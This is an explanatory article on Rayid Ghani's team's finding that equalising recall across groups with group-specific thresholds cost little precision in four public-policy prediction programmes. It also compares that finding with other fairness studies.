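# Rayid Ghani on whether fairness costs accuracy in public policy machine learning

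## What Ghani and his colleagues claim, and the assumption they dispute

Governments use machine learning to decide whom to help first when a programme cannot reach everyone who needs it. A model trained on past records gives each person or building a risk score, and staff start with the highest scores and continue until the money or hours run out. Such models often find people in need more reliably in one group than in another. Many researchers have assumed a fairness-accuracy trade-off, in which correcting this disparity makes the model less accurate and an agency has to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

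Rayid Ghani is a professor of machine learning and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, and earlier directed the Center for Data Science and Public Policy at the University of Chicago. He, Kit Rodolfa and Hemank Lamba measured how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fairer, mostly using systems that his group had built with a county in Kansas, the city of San Jose and the education ministry of El Salvador. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) reported in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* that the loss was negligible in the four settings they studied. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2021.

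### The measures

Suppose a city has records of 1,000 households, of which 100 will face eviction in the coming year, and has staff to visit 50. The base rate, the share of the whole population with the predicted need or outcome, is 10%. The 50 households with the highest scores are the top k, where k is the number the programme has capacity to serve. If 30 of those 50 go on to face eviction, precision at top k is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Visiting 50 households at random would give a precision of about 10%, the base rate. Recall is the share of all those in need whom the programme selects, which here is 30 out of 100, or 30%.

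As long as k stays fixed, precision and recall for the whole population rise and fall together, because both divide the same 30 households, but by different totals. The study measures accuracy as precision in the top k. Rodolfa and colleagues note that they use "accuracy" in the everyday sense of correctness at the task in hand, not to mean the statistic of the same name.

The fairness measure compares recall between groups. Suppose 60 of the 100 households at risk live in the north of the city and 40 in the south, and the model finds 24 of the northern ones and 6 of the southern. Recall is then 40% in the north and 15% in the south. Recall disparity is the ratio of the two, here about 2.7, and a ratio of 1 means parity. Reaching parity with the same total of 30 would require finding 18 households in the north and 12 in the south.

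### Why fairness can only cost or be free

The disputed assumption rests on a short argument. Of all the possible ways to choose k people, only some satisfy a given fairness condition, such as equal recall. The most accurate of these fair selections cannot be more accurate than the best selection overall, because it is itself one of the possible selections. Requiring fairness therefore lowers the highest achievable accuracy unless some fair selection ties for the most accurate.

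In February 2020, Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told a task force of the US House of Representatives that it is "inevitable" that models constrained to be fair will be less accurate, "because we are specifying additional conditions to be met beyond just accuracy" (*Testimony of Prof. Michael Kearns*, 2020). His argument doesn't quite support that claim, since a fairness constraint can leave accuracy unchanged. It also establishes only the direction of any effect and not its size, so the loss could be one household in 30 or 25 in 30.

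The large loss is easy to produce. If the city drew its 50 households by lot, it would on average reach 5% of those at risk in the north and 5% in the south. That would be parity, but the city would find only 5 at-risk households where the model found 30. Ghani made this objection himself when he testified at the same hearing. He told the task force that any definition of fairness is achievable and that some random decisions will be fairly fair, but that they will not reach the people who need the help. "The question is, at what cost?" he asked, according to *Equitable Algorithms* (2021), the House Financial Services Committee's printed record of the hearing.

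Kearns also wanted to measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer. He proposed varying the disparity that a model may show, from none upwards, and recording the best accuracy at each level. The people with a stake in the decision would then pick a point on the resulting curve. The 2021 paper can be read as a measurement near one end of that curve, where the disparity is close to zero, in four real programmes. On this reading, Ghani and Kearns do not contradict each other about the mathematics, but they differ in how large they expect the loss to be and in whether an agency should expect a painful choice.

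The argument is also limited because it applies to the best possible selection, which no agency has. Agencies rely on a model's predictions, fitted to past data, and a constraint can make those predictions more accurate or less accurate. A similar point came up at the hearing when the chairman, Bill Foster, assumed that a fairness constraint would lower a lender's profits. Ghani answered that this was "not a guarantee", because a bank that has never lent to a certain kind of applicant has no record of how such people repay, so a rule that makes it lend to them may uncover good customers. He offered no data for this, and his point is about what lenders don't know. But it explains how a measured change in accuracy can be slightly positive without contradicting any theorem.

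### Why recall is the measure of fairness

Fairness has many definitions, and they conflict. In *Equitable Algorithms*, his written testimony to the House, Ghani (2020) lists five things people might mean by a fair lending system and notes that not all of them can hold at once. A finding that fairness reduces accuracy only slightly therefore applies to only one definition, and the choice of definition needs a reason.

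Ghani's reason is that the harm an error does depends on the intervention, even when the prediction is the same. He gave the task force the example of a model that predicts who may commit a crime. If the police respond by arresting the person, a false alarm does serious harm, so the concern is whether false alarms fall more heavily on one group. If the county responds by sending a mental health team, a needless visit does little harm, but missing someone who needed the team does a great deal. So in an assistive programme, which gives help to the people it selects, he looks at the people in need who are missed, and in a punitive one he looks at the people wrongly flagged.

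When places are scarce, the ratio of recalls shows differences between groups more clearly than the false negative rate, the obvious measure of missed people. The false negative rate is the share of those in need whom the programme leaves out, or one minus recall. Suppose a small programme reaches 0.8% of those in need in one group and 0.4% in another. The false negative rates are almost identical, at 99.2% and 99.6%, but the ratio of recalls is 2, meaning that a person in need has twice the chance of help in the first group. Rodolfa and colleagues connect this ratio with "equality of opportunity", a term they take from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and his co-authors, which means that among people who need the benefit, each group should have the same chance of getting it.

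This reasoning holds only if the help actually benefits people and selecting someone by mistake does them little or no harm. A result about recall also doesn't carry over to bail decisions or fraud investigations, where the relevant errors are false positives.

### Los Angeles, 2020

The forerunner of the 2021 paper was a project with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, which prosecutes misdemeanours in the city. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, describe a new unit in that office that wanted to stop the same people from returning again and again on minor charges. Its staff would write individual plans for social services, to replace the usual sentence if the person was charged again. Cases move too fast to write a plan after the new charge, so the unit needed to know in advance whose plans to prepare. The team took 150 people as a reasonable workload.

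The label, the recorded outcome that the model learned to predict, was a new jail booking or a new City Attorney case within six months. At the start of 2017, the data held 415,614 people with more than one earlier booking or case, and 18,374 of them (4.4%) returned in the next six months. Of the 150 people the model ranked highest, 109 returned, a precision of 72.7%, which is more than sixteen times the base rate. Recall, the share of all returning people who were on that list, was only about 0.6% because the programme was very small relative to the need.

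Recall was similar for Black and white people and clearly lower for Hispanic people. The team's remedy was to use a different score cut-off for each racial or ethnic group, set so that recall would be equal. They worked out several versions for the City Attorney. Whether American law permits a public body to do this is disputed.

| Option | People selected | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 150 scores, no adjustment | 150 | 72.7% |
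| Equal recall, same size | 150 | 70.7% |
| Recall proportional to prevalence, same size | 150 | 70.7% |
| Equal recall, larger programme | 218 | not given |
| Recall proportional to prevalence, larger programme | 228 | not given |

The larger programmes keep all of the original 150 people and add others from the under-represented groups until those groups' recall catches up, which takes roughly 50% more work. If the size stays at 150, people with slightly lower scores have to replace some of the original selections, and precision falls by two percentage points, from 109 correct selections to 106.

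A decrease of three people is small, and smaller than the model's ordinary drift. When the team later checked its predictions for the second half of 2017, 104 of the top 150 had returned, five fewer than in the first half, with no fairness adjustment involved. But the decrease of three was measured in one city over one half-year, and it could easily have been zero or six. Rodolfa and colleagues called it "modest", and wrote in the same paper that any process that balances equity and efficiency faces an "inherent trade-off", even where the process hides it.

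Equal recall also gave places to far more Hispanic people and fewer Black people than the unadjusted top 150 did. The proportional option exists partly for this reason. Under it, a group's recall rises with its prevalence, the share of its members who return, so the programme reaches a larger share of the people who will return in groups where repeated contact with the courts is more common. The team's targets for the enlarged programme, 1.04% for Black people and 0.66% for white people, imply that Black people in the data returned about 1.6 times as often as white people. With 150 places, the proportional option selected about as many Black people as the unadjusted list and still included many more Hispanic people.

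The team bases its argument for proportional recall on what happens after people are selected. If the plans work equally well for everyone, equal recall improves outcomes in each group at the same pace and leaves the existing gap unchanged, while proportional recall should narrow it over time. The team acknowledges that this assumption of equal effect is untested. Both options had the same precision, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either, and the City Attorney's Office had to choose between them as a matter of policy.

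### The claim of 2021 and what became of it

In the later paper, Rodolfa and colleagues asked whether the Los Angeles result was peculiar to that city. Their central claim is that fairness-accuracy trade-offs are "negligible in practice", which they limit to "each setting studied". In all four settings, precision changed by less than one percentage point. They present the settings as counterexamples to the belief that reducing disparities must either appreciably reduce accuracy or require novel and complicated methods. They used the same simple method as in Los Angeles, setting a separate cut-off for each group after training the model.

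They hedge the finding in several places. It is empirical, and they leave the mechanism to later research. It concerns programmes with few places, and they expect that larger programmes may face larger trade-offs. Results might differ for other measures of fairness, or for fairness across race and sex at once. They ask practitioners elsewhere to "question this assumption" in their own work. That is a fair use of counterexamples, which can show that a large trade-off is not universal but not how common it is.

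Ghani's public wording was broader. In *Machine Learning Can Be Fair and Accurate*, the university's announcement of the paper (Aupperlee, 2021), he says "You actually can get both" and adds that nobody has to sacrifice accuracy to build a fair system. Taken alone, these statements aren't limited to the settings studied. But he also attaches the condition that developers must deliberately design for fairness, saying "Off-the-shelf systems won't work." Evidence supports this condition, since the unadjusted models showed marked disparities in all four settings.

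The size of the trade-off also depends on the method. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021), Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani tested a range of remedies. One of these, training many models and picking a fairer one, generally required considerable decreases in precision. The group's claim of a negligible trade-off, made the same year, therefore applies only to adjusting thresholds and not to fairness measures in general.

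By October 2022, Ghani was wording the claim more carefully. In *Do we have to sacrifice accuracy in order to be fair?*, the slides for a talk on the same work, he answers the title question with "We may not have to". He reports that results varied a great deal between methods and contexts, and that only adjusting scores after training consistently made predictions fairer, which it did without reducing accuracy "in these contexts". The limitations he lists include that the work covers only problems where recall is the right measure, and that it leaves open what happens when an agency does not know which group people belong to and has to estimate it. He also presents the Los Angeles figures as a "policy menu", in which each of the two fairer options has an additional cost of 2%.

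In September 2023, Ghani testified to a Senate committee about how governments buy AI systems. In that testimony, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (Ghani, 2023), he repeated the condition that any system affecting people's lives must be explicitly designed to increase equity, and warned that one built for efficiency alone may leave behind people who are harder or costlier to help. He did not repeat the claim that systems can be made fairer without losing accuracy. In an interview with Carnegie Mellon University that month, he spoke of AI's "potential" to reduce gaps in access to services such as education and health care, and said it could make things worse if done badly.

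## The study of four public programmes

The 2021 claim is based on four prediction problems. Rodolfa and colleagues worked on three of them with a government that wanted to use the predictions. They built the fourth on their own, from public data on DonorsChoose, an American website where teachers ask for donations for classroom supplies.

### The four settings

| Setting | What the model predicts | k | Base rate | Groups compared |
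|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | A jail booking within 12 months | 500 people | 12% | White and non-white people (in some tests white, Black and Hispanic people) |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | A violation within the next year | 500 properties | 43% | Neighbourhoods with median income above and below $55,000 |
| School dropout, El Salvador | A student not returning the next school year | 10,000 students | 25% | Students who are old for their grade, and others |
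| Funding requests, DonorsChoose | A request not fully funded within 4 months | 1,000 requests | 24% | Schools with more and less poverty |

Johnson County, in the suburbs of Kansas City, wanted its mental health centre to contact people before they went back to jail. The county linked records from its jail, mental health centre, ambulance service and local police. A model ranked people with a history of mental health need who had left jail in the past three years. The crisis team had capacity for about 100 people a month, according to Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025) in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*. Of the 100 people the model ranked highest in the last year of test data, 82 went back to jail within a year. That was a 12% improvement on ranking people by their bookings in the previous year.

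San Jose has more than 4,500 apartment buildings, hotels and other multi-unit properties, and too few inspectors to visit them all every year. The city already sorted properties into tiers by risk, but it revised the tiers only every three to six years. On historical data, the team's model had 30% higher precision than the tiers. The team's early models favoured higher-income areas, so buildings with serious violations were more likely to go uninspected in poorer areas.

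In El Salvador, between 15% and 29% of students failed to return to school each year from 2010 to 2016. The study covers the state of San Salvador, with about 300,000 students in each yearly cohort. At a base rate of 25%, about 75,000 students would not return, so even a perfect list of 10,000 would reach only about 13% of those in need. The education ministry was concerned about disparities by gender, by age and between urban and rural areas. The team focused on students at least two standard deviations older than the average for their grade, because its first analyses had found large disparities for this group. This choice makes the test harder, because the method has larger disparities to correct.

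The DonorsChoose problem did not come from a partnership, and no agency had asked for the predictions, so the team imagined a service that would review and advise on 1,000 struggling requests in each two-month window. It compared schools where at least 65% of pupils receive free or cheaper lunches with other schools. The team included this problem because DonorsChoose had released its data in 2014, whereas confidentiality agreements cover the records from the two American governments and El Salvador. The team has also published its code and the DonorsChoose model outputs, so outsiders can rerun the full analysis, but only for this problem.

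Before any adjustment for fairness, the models had roughly twice the precision of random selection in San Jose, El Salvador and DonorsChoose, and more than four times the precision in Johnson County. If they had done no better than random selection, the study could not have tested whether making them fairer reduced their accuracy.

### How the adjustment works

The adjustment leaves the model alone. It takes the finished scores and settles how many of the k places each group receives. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions*, set out the procedure for Los Angeles, and the 2021 study applies it with equal recall as the target:

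1. Take a past period for which the outcomes are on record. Rank the people within each group from the highest score to the lowest, breaking ties at random.
2. Go down each group's list and note the recall reached at each person, counting everyone from the top of the list down to that point.
3. Merge the lists into one, ordered by recall, lowest first.
4. Take the first k people on the merged list and count how many come from each group.
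5. In the next period, give each group that number of places and fill them with its highest-scoring members.

Because recall never falls as a list gets longer, each group has reached about the same recall wherever the merged list stops, and each k allows only one way to divide the places, apart from ties.

The procedure amounts to setting a separate score cut-off for each group, but the team carries forward each group's number of places rather than its cut-off. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* explains that scores drift from one period to the next. Last year's cut-offs might therefore select 430 or 580 people this year for a programme with 500 places. Fixing each group's number of places keeps the total at k, and each group's cut-off becomes the score of the last person selected from it.

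In an invented example, a programme has 100 places. Group A contains 200 people in need and group B contains 100. With one threshold for everyone, the programme selects 80 people from A, of whom 60 are in need, and 20 from B, of whom 15 are in need.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in need | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| One threshold: people selected | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| One threshold: selected and in need | 60 | 15 | 75 |
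| One threshold: recall | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| Group-specific thresholds: people selected | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| Group-specific thresholds: selected and in need | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Group-specific thresholds: recall | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Precision with one threshold is 75%, and the recall disparity is 2. The programme now moves 15 places from A to B, replacing the 15 lowest-scoring people selected from A with the next 15 on B's list. Ten people in each set of 15 are in need, so precision stays at 75%. Recall becomes 25% in both groups.

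The swap does not lower precision here because need is equally common among the people who leave and the people who enter. If only 7 of the 15 newcomers had been in need, precision would have fallen to 72%. Recall in B would have reached only 22%, so the programme would have had to move more places to reach parity. How often the first case occurs in practice has to be tested on real data.

The choice of this adjustment matters less than it might seem. Rodolfa and colleagues also examined a more elaborate method by the computer scientist Elisa Celis and her co-authors, which finds the best predictions under a fairness constraint. Rodolfa's team showed algebraically that, when the target is equal recall and everyone's group is on record, the method reduces to multiplying each group's predicted probabilities by a constant. This does not change anyone's rank within a group, so for a given k it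 gives the same selection as group-specific thresholds.

### Testing on later periods

The study relies on temporal validation, training a model on one period and testing it on a later one. This matches deployment, when an agency has to divide the places before it knows who will return to jail or leave school. Dividing the places and measuring the result on the same records would have made recall equal by construction.

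Each test uses three points in time, which the paper labels t−2, t−1 and t0. For a school system they might be the student cohorts of 2014, 2015 and 2016:

- **2014 (t−2).** The team trains many models on the 2014 students, using the record of who came back the next year.
- **2015 (t−1).** The models score the 2015 students. The team compares the scores with what happened to those students, chooses a model that performs well and works out how many places each group should have.
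- **2016 (t0).** The team retrains the chosen kind of model on data up to 2015 and scores the 2016 students. It fills the places in the numbers fixed at the previous step, and then checks precision and recall against the real outcomes.

The cohorts are spaced far enough apart in time for the outcomes to be known before the next step begins. DonorsChoose requests, for example, have four months to receive donations. Without this gap, information from the future could leak into the training data and make the predictions look better than they would be in use. After each test, the team moves all three points forward in time and repeats the process, which gives several test periods per setting.

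The study used a wide range of models. For Johnson County, these included 54 versions of a random forest (which averages many decision trees), 8 versions of logistic regression, and simple rules such as ranking people by their recent jail bookings.

Temporal validation imitates deployment, but the fairness results all come from historical records. Johnson County began a field trial of the model and the outreach in May 2019. The trial drew people from high, middle and low risk tiers and compared those the county tried to contact with a control group. It did not test group-specific thresholds. In the paper on that trial, Rodolfa and colleagues write that they "will be implementing these methods" as they work towards regular use. The paper is dated 2025, but its latest data extract is from January 2021.

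### What happened to precision

The team began with Johnson County and a single test period, with outcomes from April 2018 to April 2019. It measured every model twice, once with a common threshold and once with group-specific thresholds. Every unadjusted model had a significant disparity between white and non-white people, so the county could not have removed the disparity by choosing a different one of these models.

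After the adjustment, precision fell by 0.0006 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0087. On a list of 500 people, that is an average loss of 0.3 correct selections, though a single model typically gained or lost about four. The average includes weak models that no agency would use, so it is a rough guide to what the county would have experienced.

The main comparison uses only the models that the team would have selected at each point in time, in all four settings, which is closer to an agency's position. Before adjustment, the disparities in recall ranged from 50% in Johnson County, in favour of white people, to as much as 250% in El Salvador. The El Salvador figure is unstable because it comes from few test periods and one cohort had a much lower disparity than the rest. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* covers the same four settings with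 somewhat different sets of models and gives a range of 30% to 100%, so the size of the starting disparities is uncertain.

Group-specific thresholds greatly reduced these disparities on the later, unseen data, and precision stayed within one percentage point of the unadjusted models'. The team also ran a t-test on the difference in each setting.

| Setting | Test periods | p-value for the difference in precision |
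|---|---|---|
| Johnson County | 10 | 0.84 |
| San Jose | 9 | 0.47 |
| El Salvador | 5 | 0.71 |
| DonorsChoose | 10 | 0.83 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the adjustment had no effect on precision. All four p-values are far above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the tests detected no loss of precision, though with so few periods they could easily miss a small one. The limit of one percentage point is more informative. It amounts to at most 5 people in Johnson County, 5 properties in San Jose, 10 requests on DonorsChoose and 100 students in El Salvador. Whether 100 students is negligible is partly a matter of judgement, even on a list of 10,000.

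It made no practical difference whether the team adjusted all the models and then picked the most precise, or picked the most precise and adjusted only that one. An agency with a working model could therefore keep it and add the adjustment at the end.

### Small groups, list size and composite models

For Johnson County the team also balanced recall across white, Black and Hispanic people at once. Without adjustment, recall for white people was 40% to 100% higher than for Black people, depending on the period. With adjustment, the ratio of white to Black recall was close to 1 in every period. The ratio between white and Hispanic people also improved but varied more from one period to the next. Hispanic people made up only about 11% of each cohort, and recall fluctuates more in a small group. If a programme finds 25 people in need from one group, finding one more or one fewer changes that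 group's recall by 4%.

The jumps were largest for composite models, which the team tested as a more complicated alternative to the simple adjustment. A composite model uses, for each group, whichever model performs best on that group. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors proposed the idea because better predictions for each group might make the selection both more accurate overall and fairer. Scores from different models are not comparable, so the team used the same recall-balancing procedure to divide the places between the groups. Composite models were about as precise as a single adjusted model in all four settings, but they removed less of the disparity for Hispanic people in Johnson County.

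Rodolfa and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which means mistaking chance patterns in past data for lasting ones. When many models are compared on a small group, the one that scores best is likely to have been lucky in that period, so its precision will look better than it is. In an invented example, the programme needs to find 25 Hispanic people in need to reach parity. If the chosen model appears to have a precision of 70%, the procedure sets aside 36 places. If its precision in the next period is really 50%, those places reach only 18 people in need, and Hispanic recall falls short. A single model is less vulnerable to this problem because the team judges it on all 500 people selected, and any later drop in precision is likely to affect every group in a similar way. The composite models did select too few Hispanic people, which fits this explanation.

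The team tested the explanation further by resampling the Johnson County data so that the Hispanic share of the population varied from 5% to 38%. It kept the ratio of Black to white people constant and the list at 500. Composite models did worse than the single adjusted model when the Hispanic share was low and matched it once the share passed 20%, as expected if small numbers were the cause.

A composite can also use models that are each trained on only one group's records, which leaves each model with less data. In the companion comparison of methods, this version lost considerable precision in San Jose and produced a disparity in the opposite direction. The San Jose dataset had only 4,593 properties, while the next smallest dataset had 61,192 people.

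Finally, the team varied the size of the programme, k, in Johnson County and found almost identical precision with and without adjustment at every size tested. The single adjusted model reduced the disparities for both Black and Hispanic people at every size, while the composite was weakest on short lists. The 2021 paper's abstract describes the result as robust to the scale of resources and the relative size of groups, but the evidence on both points comes only from this county.

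The results might differ much further down the list. When Rodolfa and colleagues examined the Johnson County model for the field trial, they found that among the highest scores it distinguished people who would return to jail from those who would not about equally well in each racial and ethnic group. In the middle and lower ranges, it did so less well for Black people than for white or Hispanic people.

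## Why the cost was small, and where it may be larger

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two likely reasons for their result, though they tested neither. There were few places, so many people in need fell on both sides of the cut-off, and the models may have predicted about equally well for each group.

### Two proposed causes

Need far exceeded capacity in both El Salvador, which had 10,000 places for roughly 75,000 likely dropouts, and San Jose, which could inspect 500 properties when about 2,000 of the 4,593 had violations. The San Jose model had about twice the precision of random selection, so roughly 430 of its 500 choices had violations, and more than 1,500 other properties with violations were left off the list. Some of those would have scored only slightly below the last property chosen. When an agency raises the cut-off for one group and lowers it for another, it loses some people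 in need who were just above the old cut-off and gains others who were just below it. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* offers a similar explanation, that when need far exceeds capacity, many lists of the same length are equally precise and some are fairer.

A longer list includes people with lower scores, fewer of whom need help. Each place moved to a group then raises its recall by less, so the agency has to move more places to close the same gap, and more of the people added don't need help. Rodolfa's team expects larger trade-offs in programmes with longer lists. Its only check on list length, in Johnson County, showed no sign of this. Either the longest lists were still short compared with the need, or the scarcity of people in need at lower scores matters less than the team thought.

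The second cause is easier to see in the invented programme with 100 places, where moving 15 places from group A to group B made recall equal without reducing accuracy. Suppose the model now ranks group B poorly, so that people in need become rare soon after the top of B's list. The programme then has to move 20 places instead of 15 to make recall equal.

| | Places moved from A to B | People in need dropped from A | People in need added from B | Recall in both groups | Precision |
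|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ranks both groups well | 15 | 10 | 10 | 25% | 75% |
| Model ranks group B poorly | 20 | 14 | 8 | 23% | 69% |

The programme pays twice for the poor ranking, because it moves more places and gets less from each one.

The accuracy lost in a swap depends on how far apart the two groups' cut-offs are. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that 60% of the people who score 0.6 turn out to be in need, whichever group they belong to. If both groups start with a cut-off of 0.6, the last person selected from A and the first person passed over in B are equally likely to be in need, so swapping them loses nothing on average. Later swaps lose more as the cut-offs separate. If A's cut-off ends at 0.65 and B's at 0.55, the last swap loses a tenth of a correct selection on average and a typical swap loses half that, so 15 swaps lose less than one correct selection. If B's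 cut-off has to fall to 0.2, 20 swaps lose four or five correct selections.

In theory, a fairness rule can greatly reduce accuracy even when places are scarce. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) define the price of fairness as the largest number of correct selections possible without a fairness rule, divided by the largest number possible with it. They show that under a strict limit on places, the price of equal recall can be unbounded if a model predicts much better for one group than for another.

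Suppose a programme has 50 places for two groups of 1,000 people, each with 100 in need, and its model predicts perfectly in the first group but no better than chance in the second. Without a fairness rule, all 50 places go to people in need in the first group. Equal recall sends about 45 of the places to the second group, where only one selection in ten is correct, so the programme reaches about 9 people in need in total. It would reach about 5.5 times as many without the rule, or about 50 times as many in larger groups with a base rate of 1%.

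Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a looser rule that limits how much fairness can reduce the number of people in need a programme reaches. For each group, the rule compares the number reached with the number the programme could have reached by giving that group every place. In the example, the programme could reach 50 people by giving every place to one group, or 5 by giving every place to the other, so it would split its places equally and reach 27 or 28.

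Rodolfa and colleagues warned that if the data predict the outcome much less well for one group, both the initial disparity and the loss of accuracy from removing it could be larger. Their results suggest that none of the four programmes was close to the extreme case.

### Other methods on the same four problems

The loss of accuracy also depends on the method. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* compares six kinds of remedy on the four problems from the 2021 study. Two change the training data, either by deleting the protected attribute, such as race, or by resampling the records. The team tried six resampling strategies, which altered the balance between groups, the share of positive labels within them, or both. A third remedy, developed by the computer scientist Muhammad Bilal Zafar and his co-authors, constrains training so that false negative rates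 are nearly equal across groups.

| Method | Johnson County | San Jose | El Salvador | DonorsChoose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the protected attribute | Slightly less fair | No effect | Somewhat fairer, with a moderate loss of precision | Somewhat fairer |
| Resampling | No strategy gave fair results | No strategy gave fair results | Many strategies helped | Many strategies helped |
| Constrained training | Slightly fairer | Slightly fairer | Clearly less fair | Slightly fairer |
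| Group-specific thresholds | Much fairer | Much fairer | Much fairer | Much fairer |

Policymakers often suggest deleting the attribute as the first remedy. This does little because other columns can contain much the same information, and it can do harm because a model may need the attribute to predict well for the smaller group.

Constrained training failed because programmes with a fixed number of places do not select people at the cutoff where the method equalises error rates. That cutoff is the score at which the model's prediction switches from no to yes, usually 0.5. Suppose that 60% of the people in need in each group score above 0.5. The constraint is satisfied, but if 300 people score above 0.5 and the programme has 100 places, staff will take the highest 100. Those may come mostly from one group, because the training did not control who scored 0.9 and who scored 0.55. In Johnson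 County, the 500 highest scores from a constrained model were no better balanced than the 500 highest from an ordinary one.

Some software avoids the problem by giving only a yes or no for each person. An agency with more yeses than places then has to choose among them at random, which lowers precision. Building the limit of k places into training would be better, but it makes the optimisation much harder, and the team knew of no method that did so while also enforcing fairness.

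The fourth remedy is to train many models and choose a fairer one. The team tried capping either the disparity or the loss of precision, at eight levels each. In DonorsChoose, removing the disparity meant giving up nearly half of the model's precision. In Johnson County, the selected models still had an average recall disparity of 1.27 after a large loss of precision, and in San Jose no cap reduced the disparity at all. Results like these depend on which models the team happened to train, even though they resemble the theoretical trade-off curve when plotted. Group-specific thresholds achieved fairness on the same data with almost no loss of precision, so an agency that only compared models would have wrongly concluded that fairness required a large one.

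Only the remaining two remedies, group-specific thresholds and composite models, worked consistently, and both set a separate cut-off for each group. To test whether those cut-offs explained the composites' success, the team also built composites with one common cut-off. These were neither fairer nor more accurate than the original models. Adding group-specific thresholds to the other remedies also made their results fairer, but no more precise than using the thresholds alone.

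An agency that cannot use separate cut-offs therefore loses the one remedy that sacrifices little accuracy. In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) design a method for this situation, with a single threshold for everyone. They regard group-specific thresholds as unlawful in areas such as American hiring and lending, although they accept that these can give better combinations of fairness and accuracy. With a single threshold, the number of places leaves little room for adjustment. If a programme can serve 25% of people, the cut-off cannot go below the score that admits 25%, even to improve equity. In more than 80% of the configurations they tested, the limit on places determined the final threshold, whatever weight they had given to fairness.

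### Evidence from other settings

The strongest contrary evidence about thresholds themselves comes from criminal justice. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied decisions to detain or release people awaiting trial, using data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They predicted who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years and fixed the share detained at 30%. For each of three definitions of fairness, they then looked for the rule that would prevent as much violent crime as possible while meeting that definition.

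| Fairness rule | What must be equal for Black and white defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime by people released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share detained | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | The share detained among people who would not reoffend violently | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | The share detained among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

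"Low risk" here means that the person would go free under the rule that considers only public safety.

A poor choice of method can't explain these costs, because Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the best rule under each definition uses separate thresholds for different groups, the kind of adjustment Ghani's team recommends. But their study differs from Ghani's work in that detention is punitive and none of the three definitions is equal recall. A single threshold would have detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants, so making those shares equal meant replacing about a sixth of the detention list. The list also covered 30% of all defendants, compared with about 3% of students in El Salvador and 11% of properties in San Jose, so the swaps probably took place where the scores were less informative.

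The percentages are not comparable with changes in precision either. In the invented programme where precision falls by six points, the number of people in need who miss out rises by less than 3%, from 225 to 231. The Florida study shows that group-specific thresholds can involve a substantial trade-off under other fairness rules, but it doesn't contradict the 2021 result.

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, ran a broader test of a different method in medicine. They used three American databases, the largest with about 8 million patients, to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. For each of 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic (race and ethnicity, sex or age), they trained neural networks with a penalty for unfairness and increased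 the penalty in ten steps.

Penalties aimed at equal error rates made predictions worse for every group, with few exceptions, and larger penalties did more harm. Penalties that pushed the groups' predictions towards the same distribution had more mixed effects. One of them improved readmission predictions for Black patients at Stanford. With it, the model ranked a readmitted patient above a non-readmitted one 69% of the time, up from 66%. In another case, a strong penalty for unequal treatment of men and women increased that inequality.

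This is good evidence that penalties in training can reduce a model's performance, and it agrees with what Ghani's team found for every remedy except thresholds. It is weak evidence about thresholds, because Pfohl and colleagues measured how well a model ranks patients within each group, and group-specific thresholds don't change that ranking. They also concede that penalties may exaggerate the trade-off compared with training under an explicit constraint.

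Two other studies support parts of the 2021 claim. In *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021) trained 960 versions of each of two fairness-aware models on four standard datasets. They then used separate data to choose the fairest version that was at least as accurate as an ordinary model. On records of criminal defendants, one of these models reduced the gap between white and non-white people in the share predicted to reoffend from 14.5 to 2.6 percentage points, while accuracy on new data rose from 68.8% to 69.4%. On patient records, the gap between age groups fell only from 39.7 to 38.9 points.

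Islam and colleagues give two reasons why a model can be made fairer without losing accuracy. A fairness penalty can stop the model from fitting chance patterns in its training data, and many models make the same number of errors but about different people, so a fairer one can be chosen. The second reason resembles the Ghani team's explanation for its own result, that many lists of k people are equally precise. But Islam's team sought only some improvement in fairness, and it accepts that the trade-off generally holds when the fairness requirement is strict. Ghani's team aimed for full parity in recall, which is a harder test on that one measure.

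The best support for the method comes from *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023). Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from American census surveys, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. Fairness methods are hard to compare because they start from models of different quality and remove different amounts of disparity. So Cruz and Hardt first removed the effect of each fairness method by choosing the thresholds that made its model as accurate as possible. They then took the most accurate resulting model and set group-specific thresholds on it for every level of disparity. At each level, this model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error.

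Their result means that an agency with tabular records, the usual kind in public policy, has little reason to try anything more elaborate. But even with the best method, reducing disparity can reduce accuracy. Cruz and Hardt also used a stricter definition of fairness than equal recall, requiring equal false positive rates as well. Equalizing both rates exactly can force an agency to make some decisions at random for the groups it predicts best.

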